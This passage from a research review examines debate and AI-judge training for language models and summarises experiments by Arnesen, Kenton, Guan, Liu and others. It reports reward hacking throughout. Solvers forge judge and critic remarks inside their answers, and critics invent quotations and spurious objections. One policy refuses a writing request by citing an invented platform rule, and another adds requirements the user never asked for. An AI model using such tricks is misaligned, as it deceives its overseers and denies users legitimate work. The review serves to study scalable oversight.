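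The judge contributed very little. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and Jiang and colleagues found that the judge adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Nearly all the errors were therefore what they call agreement traps, in which the model with the right answer gives it up. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude together were only about 38% accurate, compared with 64% for Claude alone.

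Jiang and colleagues attribute the successes to good calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. But their figures suggest that the models were usually about as confident in their mistakes as in their correct answers, so a judge could not use their confidence to spot a trap. They converted "high" confidence into a probability of 0.75 and scored it by squared error, so a model that always said "high" would score 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong. The measured scores were 0.07 to 0.14 when the models were right and 0.41 to 0.55 when they were wrong.

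The weakest judges did about 6 points better with this protocol than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. The protocol also assumes that both models are honestly trying to find the truth. A dishonest model could get a wrong answer accepted by holding to it until its partner gave in.

### The same arguments with and without a graph

Very few experiments compare a structured format with a free one on the same task. Han and colleagues come closest. A language model that read their argument graphs and gave its own verdict was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% for one that judged from text, a difference of 25 questions out of 2,186. The judge with the graph also received scores and another model's direct estimate of the answer, so the graph's links may account for little or none of the gain.

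How the researchers used the graph mattered more. When they replaced DF-QuAD with credibility scores and marks for the arguments accepted under grounded semantics, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 75.4%, about the same as for the model that simply read the graph. The only direct comparison therefore gives some support for using a weighted formula, but almost none for showing a judge the graph's arrows.

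The debates that Sanayei and colleagues used would allow a cleaner test, because they exist both as graphs and as plain dialogue without the links. Some judges could see the dialogue with the correct links restored, and others could see it with the links randomly rearranged. Comparing the two groups would show whether judges use the structure or only respond to a more orderly page. Measuring accuracy, however, would require debates about questions with known answers, and public policy questions rarely have them.

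## Experiments that train models through debate

Experiments with fixed models can't show whether a judge's verdicts stay reliable once a policy trains on them. The experiments that do train on the verdicts use ordinary text instead of argument graphs, so they give evidence about whether training on argued verdicts works, but not about which graph semantics to use.

### Debaters with a hidden story

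Researchers at Anthropic tried training models through debate in 2023, but judges' accuracy did not improve significantly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each defended a different answer to a question about a story the judge couldn't see. Each copy gave two speeches, and its reward was the judge's confidence in its answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained to imitate human judgements.

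On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge produced no similar gain. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated quotations from its first.

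The researchers also separated the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of replies. These are the judge's average accuracies over all stages of training:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, in one transcript | 75% |
| Debate, in which each side sees the other's first speech | 77% |

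Hearing a case for each answer accounts for seven of the nine points between the first and last rows, and letting the debaters respond to each other accounts for the other two. One-turn debates, in which the debaters could not reply, gave verdicts as accurate as those from longer debates. In graph terms, most of the difference came from the supports for each answer, and little came from attacks on the opponent's arguments.

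Ordinary direct preference optimisation records only which of two speeches did better with the judge. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it did. Two models trained with versions of this graded signal won 67% and 71% of their debates against a model trained only on which speech did better, and a third version did slightly better still. A developer can therefore improve on plain pairwise preferences by also recording how confident the judge was.

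The experiment evaluated the judge, not the policy. Because the researchers assigned the sides, half the speeches defended a wrong answer, and the experiment could not test whether training made the model's own answers more truthful.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did ask that question. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.) Their training works as follows:

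1. The policy, a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves a competition-style mathematics problem. In this role it is the solver.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, criticises the solution. In this role it is the critic.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. It votes eight times.
4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

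If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Both roles update the same policy, while the judge stays fixed. The judge can solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The policy starts slightly below that and soon overtakes it, so for most of the training the judge is weaker than the policy it supervises.

The problems have known answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress and to train one policy for comparison. They trained a second comparison policy on the judge's verdicts without a critic.

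| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Before rounding, training with true answers beats training with the judge alone by 4.67 points, and training with debate beats it by 2.11, so debate closes 45% of the gap. The figures pool three runs without a critic and four with one, but include only one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate reaches a higher peak than the judge alone, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to one problem as independent.

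### Knowing when to stop

What happened after the peak matters more than the two points. Without a critic, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, while the judge's reward kept climbing. The 72.6% is the peak accuracy of those runs, and the researchers could identify it only because they had the correct answers. A developer training a model to give advice would not have them, and would keep training past the peak because the reward was still rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off and did not fall, so stopping late did little harm.

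Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. It is right 84% of the time, and the coefficient is 0.61. If the policy then learns to get 68 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones accepted, the judge is still right 71% of the time, but the coefficient falls to 0.15 because its verdicts now contain almost no information about which solutions to reward. In the real runs, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

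One solution from late in a run without a critic shows how this happens. In the problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a pile, one at a time, and a secretary types whichever is on top when there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes next and answered 128. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, that gives k + 2 possibilities instead of one, and the total is 704. In its solution, the solver also included invented remarks from the judge and from a critic who "can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the answer.

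About 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation 30% of the way through training, and the judge's written evaluations had shrunk from about 3,000 words to 500. When a real critic took part, the solver didn't develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Such tricks also spread easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the whole process ran faster, and what the policy learned about pleasing the judge carried over better than what it learned about mathematics. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect the policy's behaviour on many others.

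However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. At any given step, the solver in a debate had therefore changed less than the solver trained without a critic, which may explain part of the delay in reward hacking. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the debate solver seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through and its accuracy then stayed steady. Training a solver without a critic at the lower rate, and comparing the two solvers when they are equally far from the starting model, would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

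### Two solutions side by side

Kenton and colleagues also tried a pairwise version, the closest this literature comes to a direct test of comparisons as a reward. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, which received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. This could be expected to improve results, because a judge who can also see a correct solution should be harder to fool with a wrong one.

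Instead, the policy hacked the reward from pairwise choices faster than it hacked the reward for single solutions. Pairwise choices trained the policy more efficiently towards what the judge liked, which included more than correctness. The researchers equalised the number of judgements by giving the single-solution judge seven votes instead of eight. The comparison was still preliminary, because no problems were held back for testing and nobody examined the transcripts to find out which tricks the policy had learned.

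Comparison might do badly here because a policy's two solutions are often both right or both wrong, and the judge then has to prefer one for something other than correctness, such as confidence or layout. If the policy is right 70% of the time and its solutions are independent, both are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%, so this happens in 58% of pairs. The real share is probably higher, because a policy tends to get the same problems right or wrong repeatedly. A judge that scores each solution separately can give full marks to two correct ones and none to two wrong ones.

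That problem is specific to tasks with right answers. Two pieces of advice about a cold are rarely equally good, so fewer comparisons between them would be uninformative. The experiment also used an AI judge's choice directly as the reward, whereas ordinary preference training fits a reward model to stored choices, often made by people. Kenton and colleagues didn't compare the pairwise version with debate on the same data, or show the judge two solutions with a critique of each. The finding is evidence against the idea that comparison protects against reward hacking, but it can't show that argument graphs would do better, because no condition included one.

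Other evidence on comparisons is mixed. In *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026), small judge models were close to guessing when they rated one piece of reasoning at a time, but consistently more stable when they compared two. Each test pair contained a correct piece of reasoning and a version written with a hint, so the two differed in a relevant way, unlike a pair of equally correct solutions. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reviews experiments that converted available numerical scores into pairs. Pairs improved mathematical reasoning and ratings of speech quality, but in early work on Atari games neither pairs nor scores were consistently better.

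Kenton and colleagues also tried having the solver write its solution as numbered steps, each with a length limit, so that the judge could check small pieces in order. Accuracy peaked lower than without the steps and then fell faster. They speculate that following the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. This is a warning for any scheme in which the policy has to write its answer as a formal structure, though numbered steps contain no attacks and the judge still read them as text. The solver would avoid this burden if an annotator or critic built the graph after the answer was finished.

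### Keeping the critic short

Debate succeeded only with a restriction. In early runs without one, the judge gave weight to length itself, so critiques grew longer and longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The solver also has little to learn from when the critic always wins, since correct and wrong solutions both earn close to zero.

The remedy was to limit each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique went over. All three limits gave similar results. The critic could still think privately at any length, and in one debate it needed fewer than 100 words to point out that the solver's claimed minimum was impossible to reach. But some errors take longer to explain, so a limit that keeps the critic from overwhelming the judge with text can also keep it from making a subtle objection clear. Kenton and colleagues regard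 finding a less restrictive method as an essential next step.

Argument graphs could use a semantics that discounts repeated points. This would remove the reward for saying the same thing at greater length, while still allowing a long explanation of a single error. It would not address short false objections, and nobody has tried it in training.

The critic behaved poorly even within the limit. Its standard prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training. Later it rarely conceded, because conceding earned no reward, and it quibbled over matters such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training also taught it to ignore that instruction, and it reached nearly the same peak accuracy as usual.

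In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they tolerate such a critic because a developer would release only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the truth, and accept that it may lie as long as the solver improves. They are less happy with the critic's bold type, capitals and talk of catastrophic flaws, which look like reward hacking.

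This is a serious limitation for argument graphs. A critic trained only to win puts pressure on the solver, but its objections may be useless as a record of what the solver got wrong.

A further experiment suggests that the judge was the main obstacle to training. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train the critic to classify fixed solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed too rarely in response to its criticism.

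### Does the critic have to learn?

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also on mathematics with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. They attribute the difference partly to the easier problems, most of which the policy could solve before training, and to the policy being deliberately handicapped by allowing it only short reasoning.

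Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of critic as Wells and colleagues until they limited its words, and they now expect a critic to hack the judge by default. The two results differ mainly on whether the solver can improve anyway. It can if correct solutions still earn somewhat more reward than wrong ones, even when the judge rejects too many of both. Enough of that difference probably remained in Wells and colleagues' runs, but apparently not in Kenton and colleagues' unrestricted runs.

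Gould and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection as a cheaper test than reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes many answers and a program keeps the one that scores highest. For each of 28 problems, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per problem. The solution the judge scores highest among ten random draws is also the highest-scoring of all 50 about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. Increasing the number of draws imitates training the model harder, without changing the model.

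The problems were coding tasks, ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean, and the debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning switched off. Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made solutions to the coding and Lean problems less accurate. Adding a critic reduced or removed this loss of accuracy. Also selecting the critic's most effective objections made almost no difference on any of the three kinds of problem, compared with using a critic that had only been told to find faults.

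This conflicts with Kenton and colleagues, who found in early runs that critics kept fixed during training did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. The difference in methods may explain the conflict. Best-of-N can only choose among answers the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can build up a trick over hundreds of steps until it appears in nearly every answer, as the impersonations did, and a critic that never changes may be unable to counter it. Arcadia Alignment's sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

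Image classification allows a version of this test in which the debaters play almost perfectly. In one experiment, a small network judged an image from four of its 36 squares, and a powerful agent chose which squares to reveal in support of its answer. With a fixed judge, a lone agent's accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the images, as it optimised harder, while accuracy under debate stayed roughly level. But debate never beat averaging the judge's opinion over random squares by more than 3 points. When the researchers trained the judge on the evidence the agents selected, a lone agent did about as well as debaters. Here the opponent mainly stopped the other side from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, which is useful but does not go nearly as far as letting a weak judge decide hard questions. The same may be true of the mathematics experiment, where debate kept the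 judge reliable but raised peak accuracy only slightly.

### When a reply helps

The debate experiments disagree about whether a rebuttal, the move that reinstates an answer in an argument graph, is worth having.

| Experiment | Judge | Effect of letting the first side reply |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | trained, story hidden | none found |
| Elasky and colleagues, fixed models | reasons before deciding | almost none |
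| Kenton and colleagues | reasons before deciding | no advantage in early runs |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | no reasoning, under 50 words | more reliable judge, higher accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment, code and puzzles | gives a one-word verdict | higher accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment, Lean proofs | gives a one-word verdict | lower accuracy |

The weakened judge was the same model as before, but without its private reasoning and with too few words to solve a problem itself. The critic learned to invent quotations from the solution or falsely claim that the solver had misread the question, and the judge usually accepted these criticisms. When the solver was allowed a rebuttal, it could respond to them, and the policy became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. However, the solver also began using capitals and making accusations of its own in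 its rebuttals.

Five of the six rows fit a pattern in which replies help more when the judge can't check objections without help. A reply tells the judge little if it can already check the objection. Elasky and colleagues also let their critic agree with the solution, which leaves fewer bad objections to refute. When the judge can't check, a false objection misleads it unless a reply refutes the objection. Human annotators working quickly outside their field may be closer to the weakened judge, so the edge from rebuttal to objection could matter a good deal for them.

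The Lean proofs are the exception. With the rebuttal, the solver won more often but its accuracy dropped, so it was persuading the judge of wrong proofs. A judge that can't follow a formal proof probably can't tell whether a defence of it is good, and the solver has the last word. Extra thinking before writing the proof helped more than debate did.

### An attempt to train the prover-estimator game

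Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol meant to withstand obfuscated arguments. The prover made claims about QuALITY stories, and larger models replaced the human judge at the last level. The main experiment used models with 1 billion parameters, and further runs used models with 3 and 8 billion.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned. The estimator's errors fluctuated without a clear downward trend, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed negative or near zero. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

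Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't turn into something that gradient-based training can learn, and they call the failure structural. Their measurements support a weaker conclusion. The prover's KL divergence from its starting model stayed almost flat, so the prover hardly changed, and the results can't establish where the incentives would have led it. In the main experiment, the prover received at most about 20 updates, one every fifth iteration for up to 100 iterations. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations.

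The protocol's guaranteed reward for honesty is also small, so it takes many debates to detect. This experiment ran only three per question, with noisy checks at the end. Guan and Hou sensibly propose training the estimator on well-formed claims first and adding the game afterwards. Whether the protocol resists obfuscation in practice remains untested, because these models never learned to argue well enough to obfuscate.

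### Tasks with no answer key

The experiments so far all used tasks with known answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied training on open-ended tasks, though without a debate. The researchers treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its ratings, trained policies against those judges, and had the large model grade the results.

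Policies trained with judges that gave a score without reasoning reached almost the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while the large model's grades rose and then fell. Bigger judges only delayed this familiar failure, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Judges that had learned to reason from the large model's written reasoning seemed to solve the problem, because the large model's grades kept rising too.

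When asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing text. It then added a marker to suggest that its answer had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a rule that banned the user's exact request. The researchers inspected over 100 outputs and found this strategy throughout. It fooled the large model even after they rewrote the grading instructions to warn against it. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which gave the policy 89.6% on a public creative writing test, above Gemini 2.5's score.

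A policy trained by a reasoning judge that compared pairs of outputs still succeeded by deception, scoring 90.8% on the same writing test and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. One of its tricks, which works especially well on comparisons, was to add requirements that the user had never stated and then meet them, so the judge marked down the other answer for ignoring them. Training also took about six times as long, because the judge had to compare every output with every other output in its group.

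Lists of criteria also failed. Liu and colleagues gave a non-reasoning judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the large model. On fixed answers, this raised the judge's agreement with the large model from 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 for the smaller reasoning judge. But the large model still rated the policy trained with the rubrics lower as training went on. Most studies of feedback compare methods by their agreement on fixed answers, but here that measure did not predict which judge would remain effective in training.

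A critic might have caught the fake policy by pointing out in one sentence that no such rule exists. But a critic that wins by persuading the judge could also invent a rule and claim that a good answer broke it. *RLAC* (2025) describes a design for free-form tasks that addresses this problem. The critic names a criterion that the answer may fail, a separate validator checks whether it does, and the results train both the critic and the policy. If the validator is right, a false objection earns the critic no reward. This design works better for objections such as "the answer gets the date wrong" than for ones such as "the answer is cold", so it covers only some of the tasks that lack an answer key.

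Debate training on open-ended tasks would face the same measurement problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger AI judge, which plays no part in training, as a stand-in for the truth. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b this way, and a policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b. AI judges may share weaknesses that people don't have, and Carro and colleagues found that people and weaker models respond differently to the same debates. So a trial on open-ended tasks would need people to read a sample of the final answers, or a program to check facts planted in the prompts, with the check hidden from the policy.
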